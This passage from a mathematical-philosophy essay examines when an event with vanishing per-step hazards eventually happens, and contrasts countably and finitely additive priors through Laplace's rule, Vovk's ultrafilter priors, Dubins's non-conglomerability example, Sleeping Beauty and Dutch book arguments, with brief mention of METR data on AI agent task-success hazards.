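Now suppose the sum is finite. Then the hazards after some step N add up to less than 1/2. For two hazards a and b, (1 − a)(1 − b) = 1 − a − b + ab, which is at least 1 − a − b. Repeating this for more factors shows that the probability of surviving from step N to any later step is at least 1 minus the sum of the hazards in between, so it is more than 1/2. S(N) is positive because it is a product of finitely many positive numbers. The survival probability therefore never falls below S(N)/2.

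The condition that every hazard is below 1 is necessary, because a single hazard of 1 ends every run at that step, however small the others are.

In continuous time, the cumulative hazard replaces the sum. *Is there a cap on longevity?* (2021) notes that if the cumulative hazard stays finite, there is a positive probability of long-term survival, which statisticians sometimes call the cure fraction.

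Eubanks (2008), in *Survival Strategies*, applies the condition to keeping data forever. Suppose each hard drive fails in a given year with probability 1/2, independently of the others. The owner replaces failed drives and adds one copy every year, so there are n copies in year n. The data are lost in year n only if all n drives fail, which has probability 1/2ⁿ. These hazards add up to 1, and the data survive forever with probability of about 0.289. A single drive has the same chance of surviving for 1.79 years. But if a disaster could destroy all the copies at once, with the same small probability every year, the hazards would sum to infinity and the data would eventually be lost.

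The proof uses only finite additivity, because it concerns the limit of S(n). Without countable additivity, this limit is only an upper bound on the probability that the event never happens. If the hazards have an infinite sum, the bound is zero, so the event eventually happens with probability one under either rule. If they have a finite sum, countable additivity requires a positive probability that the event never happens, but finite additivity allows that probability to be zero.

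### Laplace's rule

Pierre-Simon Laplace's rule of succession, which dates from the 18th century, is a well-known case in which the hazard tends to zero too slowly. After n safe steps, it gives the event probability 1/(n + 2) at the next step. The rule follows if the agent thinks that the hazard is some unknown constant q and treats all values of q between 0 and 1 as equally likely. The probability of surviving n steps is then the average of (1 − q)ⁿ over all values of q, which is 1/(n + 1). We get the same answer by multiplying one minus each hazard:

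S(n) = 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 × … × n/(n + 1) = 1/(n + 1).

The probability that the event has not happened after n steps is 1/(n + 1), which tends to zero, so the event is certain to happen. The hazards 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + … have an infinite sum, since 1/3 + 1/4 is more than 1/2, as is the sum of the next four terms, and of the next eight, and so on. The probabilities that the event first happens at step n, 1/(n(n + 1)), add up to 1, so finite and countable additivity agree here.

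The table compares Laplace's rule with a constant hazard and with a hazard of 0.01/n². All the figures are rounded.

| Hazard at step n | Sum of all hazards | Survives 10 steps | Survives 1,000 steps | Survives 1,000,000 steps | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | infinite | 0.990 | 0.368 | less than 10⁻⁴³⁴ | 0 |
| 1/(n + 1) (Laplace) | infinite | 0.091 | 0.001 | 0.000001 | 0 |
| 0.01/n² | 0.016 | 0.985 | 0.984 | 0.984 | 0.984 |

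In the last row, the hazards add up to 0.01 × π²/6, and the limit is sin(0.1π)/(0.1π), by Euler's product formula for the sine. Under countable additivity, an agent with these hazards assigns a probability of about 0.984 to the event never happening.

Under Laplace's rule, the average hazard over the first million steps is only about 0.000013, yet the agent's chance of surviving all of them is about one in a million. A low average hazard is therefore weak evidence of safety over a long run. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) have a learning agent maximise the product of its chances of avoiding catastrophe in each round. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) uses the same product, with each chance conditional on no earlier catastrophe, and explains that the total chance of catastrophe must go to zero,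 not just the average.

### Falling hazards in data on AI agents

Under Laplace's rule, the agent's estimate of the hazard falls even though it believes the true hazard is constant. A long safe run is more likely if q is small, so each safe step makes small values of q more probable. Similarly, in a group of machines with different constant hazards, those with high hazards tend to fail early, so the failure rate among the rest declines.

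The research organisation METR records how often AI agents complete tasks that take people different lengths of time. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, explained METR's results by a constant hazard for each minute that a person would need. Under this hypothesis, doubling a task's length squares the probability of success, and the task length at which an agent succeeds 80 per cent of the time is 0.32 times the length at which it succeeds half the time. METR's estimate of this ratio for Claude 3.7 Sonnet was 0.25. Ord warned that averaging over tasks with different constant hazards would produce a falling hazard overall, which makes data on long tasks hard to interpret. Later analyses did find falling hazards, and in 2026 Ord gave up the constant-hazard hypothesis.

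Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that curves of success against task length cannot show whether the hazard stays constant during a task. A shallow enough curve of the type that METR fits could come from tasks that each have a constant hazard or from tasks whose hazards rise as the work goes on.

Repeated runs give more information about the hazard than single runs. Suppose a task takes a person t minutes and has a constant hazard of λ per minute. One run succeeds with probability e^−λt, and two independent runs both succeed with probability e^−2λt, the same as one run of a task twice as long. This relation holds after averaging over tasks with different values of λ if the mix of values does not depend on task length. So if hazards are constant, the task length at which two runs both succeed half the time is half the length at which a single run does. The single-run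 length is at least twice the two-run length if the average hazard falls during a task, and at most twice if it rises.

In an earlier release of METR's data, the ratio was below two for all five frontier models that Zhao tested, which counts against constant or falling hazards. In a later release, the result depends on how METR obtained the human times. Zhao also has to assume that a long task is like a short one that goes on for longer. Human time may be a poor measure of difficulty, and Zhao concludes that researchers would need to test the same task at several lengths to distinguish this from a rising hazard.

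Better experiments could settle how the hazard changes over the range of lengths they cover. But whether the hazards have a finite sum depends on all the later steps. Any record of the first million steps is compatible with a constant hazard of 0.001 from then on, or with hazards that fall like 1/n². The agent's probability of permanent survival therefore always depends partly on its prior.

### Kolmogorov's remark about events of probability zero

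So far, the hazards have been positive. Kolmogorov's 1933 book contains a remark about events with probability zero at every trial. It is in the first chapter, in a short section on how probability applies to experiments, and the English edition, *Foundations of the Theory of Probability* (Kolmogorov, 1950), calls it Remark 2. The section gives two principles for an experiment that one can repeat any number of times:

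- In a large number of trials, the proportion in which an event happens will almost certainly be close to its probability.
- If an event's probability is very small, it will almost certainly not happen in a single trial.

In the remark, Kolmogorov noted that an event of probability zero need not be impossible. Under the second principle, it is practically impossible in one trial but could still occur in a long enough series. The first principle implies only that it will happen in a very small proportion of the n trials, and Kolmogorov added that this proportion might be 1/n. The event would then happen exactly once, as an irreversible event would.

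In the translation in *The origins and legacy of Kolmogorov's Grundbegriffe* (2018), zero probability "by no means implies" that the event will not appear. Vovk observes that the second Russian edition of 1974 has milder wording and omits the example of 1/n.

The remark conflicts with the usual view that an event with probability zero at every trial also has probability zero of ever happening in the series. For any fixed number of trials, the usual view is right under either rule, because the probability that the event happens at least once in n trials is at most the sum of its probabilities in the separate trials, which is zero.

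It also doesn't help to replace the fixed number with a stopping rule that ends every possible series after finitely many trials, because such a rule has a maximum number of trials. If it had no maximum, we could build a series one trial at a time, always choosing an outcome after which the rule still allows arbitrarily long continuations. The rule would never end that series, which contradicts the assumption that it ends every series.

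Kolmogorov's remark can therefore be true only if the number of trials has no limit set in advance and countable additivity fails. The remark comes before the sixth axiom, which introduces countable additivity. Vovk shows that the remark is consistent with the first five axioms but not with the sixth.

This does not prove that Kolmogorov had such a probability in mind. Vovk treats the whole series as one large experiment to which the second principle applies, because probability theory would be of very limited use if it could not describe a series of experiments. He admits that Kolmogorov may not have intended this. When discussing why Kolmogorov stated two principles, Vovk also considers whether "probability zero" might have been shorthand for a very small probability, as it was for Émile Borel and other French mathematicians, but he thinks this does not fit Kolmogorov's usual rigour.

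### Vovk's two propositions

Vovk's Proposition 3 shows that an event can have probability 0 at every trial and probability 1 of happening at some trial. Intuitively, this is possible because any finite list of denials, such as "not at step 1" and "not at step 500", is compatible with the event happening later. The earlier example of two agents who disagree only about "eventually" relies on this result.

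To build an example, Vovk considers only the series in which the event happens exactly once, so each series corresponds to one value of T. A claim has probability 1 if the set of values of T that make it true belongs to a fixed free ultrafilter on the step numbers, and probability 0 otherwise.

- The claim "T = 7" is true for only one value. No finite set is in a free ultrafilter, so the claim has probability 0, and so does every claim of this form.
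- The claim "the event happens at some step" is true for every value of T. The set of all step numbers is in the ultrafilter, so this claim has probability 1.

Under this prior, the probability that T is in any given set of steps is either 0 or 1, so either "T is even" or "T is odd" has probability 1. Vovk also gives a version without this feature, in which T is in effect the winning ticket in de Finetti's fair lottery, so "T is even" has probability 1/2.

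Proposition 4 concerns claims that a fixed, finite set of trials settles. It shows that every prior satisfying Proposition 3 gives these claims the same probabilities as a prior under which the event is certain never to happen.

Suppose a finite set of trials settles a claim. The event has probability 0 in each trial, so with probability 1 it happens in none of them. The claim therefore has probability 1 if it is true when the event happens in none of these trials, and probability 0 if it is false in that case. Someone certain that the event never happens would assign the claim the same probability.

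| Claim | "It never happens" | Vovk's prior |
|---|---|---|
| It happens at step 7 | 0 | 0 |
| It happens within the first million steps | 0 | 0 |
| It happens at step n, given that it has not happened before | 0 | 0 |
| It has not happened by the end of step n | 1 | 1 |
| It happens at some step | 0 | 1 |

Every hazard in the table is zero, so the survival probability stays at 1, yet Vovk's prior gives "never" probability zero.

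Vovk also shows that the trials are independent under this prior, in the finitely additive sense. The result therefore does not rely on any dependence between trials that makes the event more likely after a long wait.

### The match between "never" and "beyond every named step"

The same match appears when only part of the prior lies beyond every named step. Under the hazards 0.01/n² used earlier, the survival probability tends to 0.984. The step probabilities add up to 0.016, and the agent can divide the other 0.984 in any proportion between "never" and "eventually, but beyond every named step".

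| Agent | Sum of step probabilities | Beyond every named step | Never | Event ever happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.016 | 0 | 0.984 | 0.016 |
| Second | 0.016 | 0.484 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Third | 0.016 | 0.984 | 0 | 1 |

Only the first agent satisfies countable additivity. The others move some of its weight on "never" to one of Vovk's priors, as in the halving example. All three have the same step probability, hazard and survival probability at every step. The third is certain that the event will happen, but for every n it assigns probability at most 0.016 to the event happening by step n.

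*Almost-Uniform Bayesian Convergence to the Truth Is Not Characterized by Countable Additivity* proves a version of this for richer observations, in which a signal may appear any number of times. It constructs a prior with half its weight on a part like Vovk's, and a second, countably additive prior that puts this half on the series in which the signal never appears. The two priors give the same probability to every claim that a fixed, finite set of observations settles. Given any finite number of observations, the first prior's probability for a claim equals the second's probability for either the same claim or one that differs only in whether the signal-free series makes it true. For example, the first prior gives "the signal appears eventually" the same probability as the second gives "the signal appears eventually or never", which is always 1.

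The same paper proves that if a finitely additive prior differs from a countably additive one, they must differ on some "open" claim, meaning one that finitely many observations would confirm whenever it is true. The result covers all the claims to which standard probability theory assigns probabilities in this setting. "The event happens at some step" is an open claim, because the agent will eventually see the event if the claim is true, although no finite number of safe steps can prove it false.

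### Certain yet never due

An agent with Vovk's prior is certain that the event will happen and, for every n, certain that it will not happen by step n. These beliefs cannot all be true, because an event that happens must happen at some step, but any finite number of them can be true together, because the event may happen after the largest n among them.

In the same section of the book, Kolmogorov also wrote that even if each of a very large number of statements is practically certain, we cannot infer that all of them are true. Vovk connects this with the lottery paradox, in which each ticket will almost certainly lose but one of them must win. The agent's beliefs are an infinite version of this paradox in which each statement has probability exactly 1. Countable additivity rules out such beliefs, because it implies that if every claim in a sequence has probability 1, then the probability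 that they are all true is also 1. An agent that accepts countable additivity and is certain of each "not at step n" must therefore be certain of "never".

A countably additive agent that is certain the event will happen can also name a step by which it is 99 per cent sure the event will have happened. That step is 4,603 with a constant hazard of 0.001, and 99 under Laplace's rule. An agent with Vovk's prior cannot name any step by which the event has even a one-in-a-million chance of having happened. If a decision's outcome is settled within a fixed number of steps, this agent has no reason to act differently from one that expects the event never to happen. For instance, it sees no benefit in a safeguard that works for a billion steps and then stops. The two agents can disagree only about choices whose results depend on the whole unlimited run.

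Some idealised processes are also certain to produce an outcome even though each possible outcome has probability zero. *The supertask of an infinite lottery* (2015) describes one that carries out infinitely many operations and ends with a single numbered ball. The probability of ending with ball 7 is less than 1/(k + 1) for every k, so it is zero, and the same is true of every other ball. However, no machine can complete infinitely many operations, and an ordinary run reaches its steps one at a time, so the example supports the claim that such beliefs are coherent more strongly than the claim that anyone should hold them about a real machine.

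When the event does happen, say at step 40, the agent sees something it gave probability zero. This also happens in continuous time, where an atom's decay at any exact instant has probability zero. But a physicist can give a positive probability to decay within a short interval around that instant. The agent gave probability zero to the event happening at any point in the first 40 steps, or even in the first 40 billion.

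## What happens when the agent learns which step it is at

If an agent loses its step counter and later recovers it, reading the counter can have strange effects when the agent's prior is finitely but not countably additive. Lester Dubins devised the standard example, which de Finetti reported in 1972.

A whole number is about to appear on a screen. Hypotheses A and B each have probability 1/2. Under A, the number comes from de Finetti's fair lottery, so every n has probability 0. Under B, n has probability 1/2ⁿ. When n appears, conditioning gives

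P(A | n) = (1/2 × 0) / (1/2 × 0 + 1/2 × 1/2ⁿ) = 0.

The denominator is positive, so this is an ordinary conditional probability. The observer becomes certain of B whatever number n appears.

To restate the example for time, let A be the hypothesis that the agent's run is endless and that it is now at an arbitrary step. Let B be the hypothesis that the run is short, with probability 1/2ⁿ that the agent is now at step n. Each step has probability zero under A and positive probability under B, so any counter reading makes the agent certain that the run is short. This happens at a reading of 3 and also at 5,000, although B gives readings that high a probability of less than 10⁻¹⁵⁰⁰.

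### The same reading under a countably additive prior

Suppose A instead gives step n the probability 1/(n(n + 1)), as Laplace's rule does for T. These probabilities fall much more slowly than B's.

| Counter reading | Probability under B | Probability under the new A | Probability of A after the reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 1/6 | 0.40 |
| 5 | 1/32 | 1/30 | 0.52 |
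| 10 | 1/1,024 | 1/110 | 0.90 |
| 20 | 1/1,048,576 | 1/420 | 0.9996 |

A reading of 10 now gives the long run a probability of about 0.90. Readings of 2, 3 and 4 count slightly against it, and every reading from 5 upwards counts in its favour. The agent's later probabilities for A, weighted by the chance of each reading, average exactly 1/2, its starting probability.

Approaching the uniform prior in stages shows how it loses this balance. Let A spread its weight equally over the first 2ᵐ steps, so that each has probability 1/2ᵐ. Readings below m then favour B, and readings above m favour A. With m = 20, A covers about a million steps, and if A is true the agent gets a misleading reading with probability 19 in 1,048,576. As m grows, this probability falls towards zero, so the counter distinguishes the hypotheses better. But the range of readings that favour B also grows. In the limit it includes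 every reading, so the agent gets a misleading reading with probability 1 if A is true.

Infinitesimal probabilities do not remove the problem. Alexander Pruss pointed out in 2012 that if every number has the same infinitesimal probability under A, the probability of A after any reading is infinitesimal instead of zero.

### Conglomerability

A partition is a list of mutually exclusive possibilities, called cells, that covers every case. In Dubins's example, the possible readings form a partition. Conglomerability requires a claim's probability to lie within the range of its conditional probabilities over the cells. The example violates this requirement because A has probability 1/2 but has probability 0 conditional on each cell.

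Countable additivity prevents this on any countable partition whose cells h₁, h₂, h₃, … all have positive probability. It implies that

P(A) = P(A | h₁) × P(h₁) + P(A | h₂) × P(h₂) + …

with weights P(h₁), P(h₂), … that add up to 1. P(A) is therefore a weighted average, which cannot lie outside the range of the numbers averaged. In Dubins's example, reading n has probability 1/2ⁿ⁺¹, so the weights add up to only 1/2 and the formula fails.

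In *The Extent of Non-Conglomerability of Finitely Additive Probabilities*, Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane (1984) proved that every merely finitely additive probability is non-conglomerable on some countable partition. They also showed that the size of the failure depends on β, the weight of the purely finitely additive part in the probability's Yosida-Hewitt decomposition. A claim's probability can lie at most β outside the range of its conditional probabilities given the cells, and some choices of claim and partition bring the gap as close to β as one likes.

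This result assumes that the probability takes infinitely many values and is defined on a family of events that contains all countable unions of its members. Schervish and colleagues proved a similar theorem for probabilities that take only finitely many values, such as Vovk's ultrafilter prior, but it relies on conditional probabilities given events of probability zero.

In Dubins's example, β is 1/2 and the gap is 1/2, the largest the theorem allows. A smaller β limits the gap. The earlier agent puts weight 0.9 on the step probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, and 0.1 on a uniform prior that agrees with natural density. One claim it can assess is that its present step is not among the first ten steps whose numbers have the same number of digits. The exceptions have density zero, so the agent gives the claim a probability of just over 0.1. When it learns how many digits the step number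 has, only finitely many steps remain possible, so the uniform part no longer matters. Each remaining step is half as probable as the one before, so the chance of being past the first ten is less than 1/2¹⁰, or about 0.001. The probability of the claim therefore drops by at least 0.099, whatever the number of digits.

Even when a prior is conglomerable on a partition, an agent can sometimes predict that what it learns will raise the probability of a hypothesis. In *Conglomerability, Disintegrability, and the Comparative Principle*, Stewart and Nielsen (2021) modified Dubins's example so that learning the number n raises a hypothesis's probability from 1/2 to 1/2 + 1/2ⁿ, which is 1 for n = 1, 3/4 for n = 2 and 5/8 for n = 3. The increase shrinks towards zero as n grows, so 1/2 is still at the edge of the range of new probabilities, and the prior is conglomerable on this partition. By the 1984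 theorem, conglomerability still fails on some other partition.

### Should an agent require conglomerability?

Conglomerability requires the probability of an event to lie within the range of its conditional probabilities on a partition. Conglomerability on all countable partitions is equivalent to countable additivity, so an argument for one is an argument for the other. Opponents reply that the argument proves too much, because it would apply equally to uncountable partitions.

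In de Finetti and Dubins's theory of conditional probability, even countably additive probabilities can fail to be conglomerable on larger partitions. *Nonconglomerability for Countably Additive Measures That Are Not κ-Additive* (2016) proves this under certain structural assumptions. Kolmogorov's theory avoids these failures, but Stewart and Nielsen note that it has its own anomalies. In the Borel paradox, for example, the conditional probability given an event of probability zero depends on how one describes the event.

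The objection is weaker for an agent that reads a step counter. The counter has countably many possible readings, and in Dubins's example each has positive probability, so the two theories agree about what the agent should believe after any reading.

Kenny Easwaran proposed another argument in 2013, based on the rule that no probability function should give every cell of a partition a lower probability than some other function does. The mixed prior in Dubins's example breaks this rule because it gives every reading half the probability that B does. Easwaran's rule implies countable additivity and nothing stronger. Stewart and Nielsen proved that, on a single partition with positive probabilities, the rule is a stronger requirement than conglomerability. People who have accepted failures of conglomerability will therefore see little reason to adopt the rule.

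### Paying not to look

Suppose two agents have lost track of time and have independent uniform priors over which step each is at. Each then reads its own counter. An agent that reads n assigns probability zero to the other being at any of the first n steps, so each agent is certain that the other has been running longer.

Schervish and colleagues attribute the underlying example to the French mathematician Paul Lévy. In it, i and j are positive whole numbers, and every pair of values has probability zero, even given any infinite set of pairs. Given any value of i, infinitely many values of j are possible but only finitely many are no larger than i, so j is larger with probability 1. By the same reasoning, given any value of j, i is larger with probability 1, so the probability that j is larger is 0. No single unconditional probability that j is larger can match both results.

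Pruss (2013), in *The Measure Problem*, turns the example into a game. Before the players see their numbers, each may assign probability 1/2 to having the larger one. At that point, a bet that wins $1 if the other player's number is larger and loses $1,000 if it is smaller has an expected loss of about $500. But after seeing their own number, whatever it is, a player is certain of winning the bet and will accept it. A player who foresees this should be willing to pay up to about $500 not to look.

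In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that an agent should never pay to avoid free evidence that it can take into account before acting. This holds when probabilities are countably additive and stakes are bounded. Pruss credits Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld with showing that the theorem always fails for non-conglomerable probabilities. They called the underlying problem "reasoning to a foregone conclusion", because the agent knows before it gets the evidence which way the evidence will move its beliefs.

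Each number in Dubins's example has positive probability, so the usual formula for conditional probability applies, whereas one could object that it does not apply to Pruss's game, where each number has probability zero. Suppose the agent must prepare for either a long run or a short one. Preparing for a long run is worth 3 units if the run is long, preparing for a short run is worth 1 unit if it is short, and the wrong preparation is worth nothing. Without reading the counter, the agent prepares for a long run and expects 1.5 units. If it reads the counter, it will become certain that the run is short and prepare for that, but before the reading it expects only 0.5 units from doing so. It should therefore give up as much as 1 unit to keep the counter covered.

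### De Finetti's reply

De Finetti admitted that the example looked paradoxical but said that such surprises seem paradoxical "only until we become accustomed to them". He also proposed that the agent pick a number k in advance, then bet on B if the reading is at most k and on A if it is higher.

This works well in the preparation example. With k = 10, the agent prepares correctly for every long run and for 1,023 out of 1,024 short ones. The expected value is about 1.9995 units, compared with 1.5 for not looking. Raising k brings the value closer to 2, but there is no best k. An agent that always prepares for a short run gets only 0.5.

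Howson (2024), in *Beyond finite additivity*, accepts that the betting strategy is sound but thinks it hides the inconsistency between the prior and the conditional probabilities. To carry out the plan with k = 10 and a reading of 5,000, the agent must prepare for a long run, which it now considers to have probability zero. De Finetti's rule therefore helps an agent that can commit to a plan before looking, but not one that decides again after each reading.

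### Giving up conditioning or reflection

In 1984 the philosopher Bas van Fraassen proposed a principle called reflection, under which your present probability for a claim, given that your future probability for it will be p, should also be p. The principle must be restricted to future beliefs that come from a sound method, since nobody should defer to beliefs formed while drunk. With that restriction, it is a natural way to express trust in your own learning.

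In Dubins's example, an agent that plans to condition knows that its future probability for A will be 0. The reflection principle therefore requires its present probability to be 0 too, which contradicts the prior of 1/2. Howson concluded in 2014 that conditioning is at fault, and that people who accept merely finitely additive probabilities must reject conditioning as a general rule for updating.

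But a new updating rule satisfies reflection only if it ignores part of the evidence. If the rule gives A a different probability after each reading, anyone who knows the agent's future probability also knows the reading. Given any reading, A has probability 0. Reflection would therefore require all the future probabilities to be 0, so they could not differ. The same argument works if the rule groups the readings into finite sets.

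A rule based on de Finetti's threshold does satisfy reflection. It gives A probability 0 after any reading up to k and probability 1/(1 + 1/2ᵏ) after any higher reading. These are the correct conditional probabilities for an agent that learns only whether the number is above k. An agent that follows the rule and reads 5,000 therefore uses only whether 5,000 is above k, and ignores the exact number.

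Another reply keeps conditioning but accepts only a modified reflection principle, on the grounds that the standard one conflicts with finite additivity. On this view, the agent can consistently hold that A has probability 1/2 now and will have probability 0 after any reading. This answers the charge of inconsistency, but the agent will still pay to keep the counter covered, because that result follows from the prior and the conditional probabilities without reflection.

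### Howson's weaker rule

Howson later changed his mind. In the 2024 paper, published after his death, he calls giving up conditioning "a strategy of despair", because conditioning is how Bayesians learn from experience. He proposes instead to exclude the fair lottery, using a rule weaker than countable additivity: if countably many claims each have probability 1, then so does the claim that they are all true.

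His reason is that certainty should carry over from premises to whatever follows from them. Finite additivity is enough for this in ordinary first-order logic, where every valid conclusion follows from finitely many of the premises. But probability theory regularly uses claims that combine infinitely many others, and finite additivity alone does not preserve certainty for these claims.

Howson's rule excludes Dubins's example. Given any reading n, A is false with probability 1, so the claim "if the reading is n, A is false" also has probability 1. By the rule, all of these claims are true together with probability 1. Some reading must appear, so A is false with probability 1, which contradicts the prior of 1/2. The rule also excludes the fair lottery itself, in which each ticket loses with probability 1.

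A small change to the example gets around Howson's rule. Suppose A gives each number n a probability of 0.01 × 1/2ⁿ and assigns the other 0.99 so that, for every n, all of it lies above n. Every combination of a hypothesis and a number now has positive probability, so the only claims with probability 1 are those that are true in every case, and the rule is satisfied. But any reading still lowers the probability of A from 0.5 to 0.01/1.01, or about 0.0099, and the agent knows this in advance. Howson's rule prevents foregone conclusions that end in certainty, but only countable additivity prevents all those that the 1984 theorem describes.

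### Sleeping Beauty and lost time

An agent that cannot read a counter still needs beliefs about its position in time. Philosophers study this with the Sleeping Beauty problem, which Adam Elga made well known in 2000. Beauty goes to sleep on Sunday, and someone tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, she wakes only on Monday. If it lands tails, she wakes on Monday, loses her memory of waking, and wakes again on Tuesday. She cannot tell the awakenings apart. The problem is to decide what probability she should give to heads when she wakes.

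"Halfers" answer 1/2 because the coin is fair and she has learned nothing new. Elga answers 1/3. He argues that "similar centered worlds deserve equal credence", where a centered world is a possible world together with a person and a time in it. Given tails, Monday and Tuesday are therefore equally probable. Given that it is Monday, heads and tails are equally probable, since the coin could be tossed that night. The three possible awakenings therefore each have probability 1/3. *Foundational puzzles on quantum universality* (2026) also arrives at 1/3 and finds that Elga's method agrees with its own for unfair coins and larger numbers of awakenings.

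Jacob Ross argued in 2010 that the usual arguments for answering 1/3 in the Sleeping Beauty problem support a general rule, which Weatherson quotes in *Ross on Sleeping Beauty* (2013). The rule is that Beauty's credence in a hypothesis should be proportional to its objective chance multiplied by the number of times she wakes if it is true. In the original problem, heads has a weight of 1/2 × 1 and tails has a weight of 1/2 × 2, so her credence in heads should be 1/3.

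Ross then considered an experiment in which Beauty wakes 2ⁿ times with chance 1/2ⁿ, for n = 1, 2, 3 and so on. The number of awakenings multiplied by its chance is always 1, so the rule makes every value of n equally probable, as in de Finetti's lottery. Beauty's beliefs about n are countably additive on Sunday but can no longer be when she wakes, even though every possible experiment ends after finitely many awakenings. An agent whose memory is wiped at every step would have the same problem with its beliefs about the length of its run.

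The products in Ross's rule add up to the expected number of awakenings. If this number is finite, dividing each product by it gives probabilities that add up to 1, so the conflict requires an infinite expected number. *To sleep, perchance to have indiscriminable collocated awakenings* objects that no such experiment could take place in our world, or in any world where the threat of death stays reasonably steady. For example, if a run has a constant 0.001 chance of ending at each step, its expected length is 1,000 steps.

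The objection is weaker when the agent does not know the hazard. Under Laplace's rule, the event happens at step n with probability 1/(n(n + 1)). If the run ends with the event, multiplying this probability by n gives 1/(n + 1), and the sum of these products over all n is infinite. Ross's rule is about known chances, so applying it to a prior extends it. But an agent that accepts indifference between its possible positions and thinks all constant hazards are equally likely has no obvious reason to reject that extension.

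*To sleep, perchance to have indiscriminable collocated awakenings* also argues that an infinite expected number of awakenings can lead to predictable losses, whatever one thinks of Ross's rule. Suppose Beauty dislikes the awakenings, and two teams have each drawn a number of awakenings from Ross's distribution. She starts with one team, and a judge offers to halve her sentence if she moves to the other. She accepts because the teams are alike. Her original team then reveals its number, and the judge offers to let her return for twice that many awakenings. Whatever the number is, she accepts, because her expected sentence with the new team is infinite, and she ends up with twice her original sentence. Countable additivity therefore does not protect an agent from such predictable losses when the stakes are unbounded.

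Weatherson tried to keep the answer 1/3 without the general rule. Ross (2012), in *All roads lead to violations of countable additivity*, replied that the attempt failed. Weatherson agreed that the original argument contained an equivocation but offered new arguments for two narrower principles: Beauty's credences should match the objective chances given that this is the first awakening, and they should also match given that it is the last. These two principles are enough to give 1/3 in the original problem.

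Weatherson's principles leave more freedom in longer experiments. If tails means waking on Monday, Tuesday and Wednesday, Ross's rule gives heads a probability of 1/4. Weatherson's principles also allow 1/5 for heads, with 1/5 for tails and Monday, 2/5 for tails and Tuesday, and 1/5 for tails and Wednesday. This freedom lets Beauty keep countable additivity in Ross's experiment by giving the middle awakenings of long runs much less weight than the first and last ones. But she then treats awakenings differently even though she cannot tell them apart.

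Pruss argues against assigning different probabilities to being different observers who have the same evidence. If you think you are more likely to be one such observer than another, the other will reason in the same way and you will disagree for no reason. With infinitely many observers, equal treatment gives each position probability zero, which again leads to failures of conglomerability. Pruss concludes that someone in this situation cannot make any informative probability judgment about what they will observe. The conclusion would also apply to an agent on an endless run with no evidence about which step it is at.

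## Whether bets can force countable additivity

De Finetti measured degrees of belief by the prices of bets. On this approach, someone who gives a claim probability 0.3 regards 30 cents as a fair price for a bet that pays $1 if the claim is true. A Dutch book is a set of bets, each at a price the person considers fair, that together lose the person money whatever happens. A Dutch book argument concludes that the beliefs behind those prices are incoherent.

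Suppose an agent assigns probability 1/4 to the event happening at step 1 and 1/8 to it happening at step 2, but 1/2 instead of 3/8 to it happening at step 1 or step 2. It will pay 50 cents for a $1 bet on "step 1 or step 2" and sell $1 bets on the separate steps for 25 cents and 12.5 cents, which leaves it 12.5 cents down. The agent loses that amount whatever happens, because it wins $1 and owes $1 if the event happens at either step, and no bet pays out otherwise.

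According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments*, R. Sherman Lehman and John Kemeny independently proved in 1955 that, conversely, no finite set of bets guarantees a loss to someone whose prices obey the finite rules of probability. An agent with prices that break these rules can refuse to bet, or may never meet a clever bookmaker, so the argument is better understood as exposing an inconsistency. In the example, the agent values the same chance of a dollar at both 50 cents and 37.5 cents.

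### A bet on every step

An agent that gives each step probability 0 of being its present one values a bet that pays $1 if it is at a particular step at nothing, so it is willing to sell that bet for nothing. If it sells one such bet on every step, it collects no money and must pay $1, because it is certainly at some step.

A similar book works against an agent with a less extreme prior. The earlier agent gives "the event ever happens" probability 3/4, although its step probabilities 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and so on add up to only 1/2. It buys a $1 bet on "ever" for 75 cents and sells a $1 bet on each step, for a total of 50 cents. If the event happens, the agent wins $1 on the bet it bought and owes $1 on one of the bets it sold. If the event never happens, no bet pays out. The agent loses 25 cents either way. In dollars, this loss equals the probability the agent places on the event happening beyond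 every step that can be named. Countable additivity removes the loss by making that probability zero.

### De Finetti's reply

De Finetti knew about this Dutch book. Under his definition, a person is incoherent only if some finite set of their bets guarantees a loss, and no finite set of these sales does. For example, an agent that sells bets on the first million steps loses a dollar if it is at one of them and breaks even otherwise.

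Every Dutch book argument assumes that a sum of fair bets is itself fair. Howson notes that de Finetti considered this strictly false, because people dislike risk, but a good approximation for a few small bets. The arguments for the finite rules need at most three bets at a time. De Finetti said that extending the assumption to infinitely many bets begs the question. For the agent, any finite number of its sales has an expected value of zero, but the complete set has an expected value of minus one dollar, so it has good reason to decline the complete set. Anyone who insists that it must accept is assuming that expected values add up over infinite sums, which the agent denies.

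In their 1993 book, Howson and Urbach used the Dutch book argument to defend countable additivity, but in 2008 Howson defended de Finetti's charge. He later added that theories like Savage's also need a separate continuity assumption to derive countable additivity.

De Finetti's definition also requires the loss to exceed some fixed positive amount in every case, as *Dominating Countably Many Forecasts* (Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane, 2014) explains. Without this requirement, a single bet would make the agent in the fair lottery incoherent. Suppose a bet costs the agent 1/n dollars if it is at step n. The agent is certain that it is past step 1,000, so it expects to lose less than a tenth of a cent. The same reasoning works for every smaller positive amount, so its expected loss is zero. It therefore regards the bet as fair, even though the bet loses money at every step. But if someone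 pays it even a tenth of a cent to take the bet, it comes out ahead at every step after 1,000.

### Limits on the stakes

If infinite sets of bets are allowed without restriction, countable additivity doesn't protect against a sure loss either. Vann McGee showed this in 1999 with a set of bets on a fair coin, and *Countable Dutch Book Arguments* (Lopez-Wild, 2026) sets out the bets in detail. The table gives the payoffs of the first four bets in pounds, according to when the first tails appears.

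| First tails | Bet 1 | Bet 2 | Bet 3 | Bet 4 | All bets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toss 1 | +3 | −4 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Toss 2 | −1 | +12 | −12 | 0 | −1 |
| Toss 3 | −1 | 0 | +32 | −32 | −1 |

Each bet has an expected profit of £1. For bet 2, this is 12 × 1/4 − 4 × 1/2. But the gambler loses on each later bet what the previous one paid, and so loses £1 overall however the coin lands.

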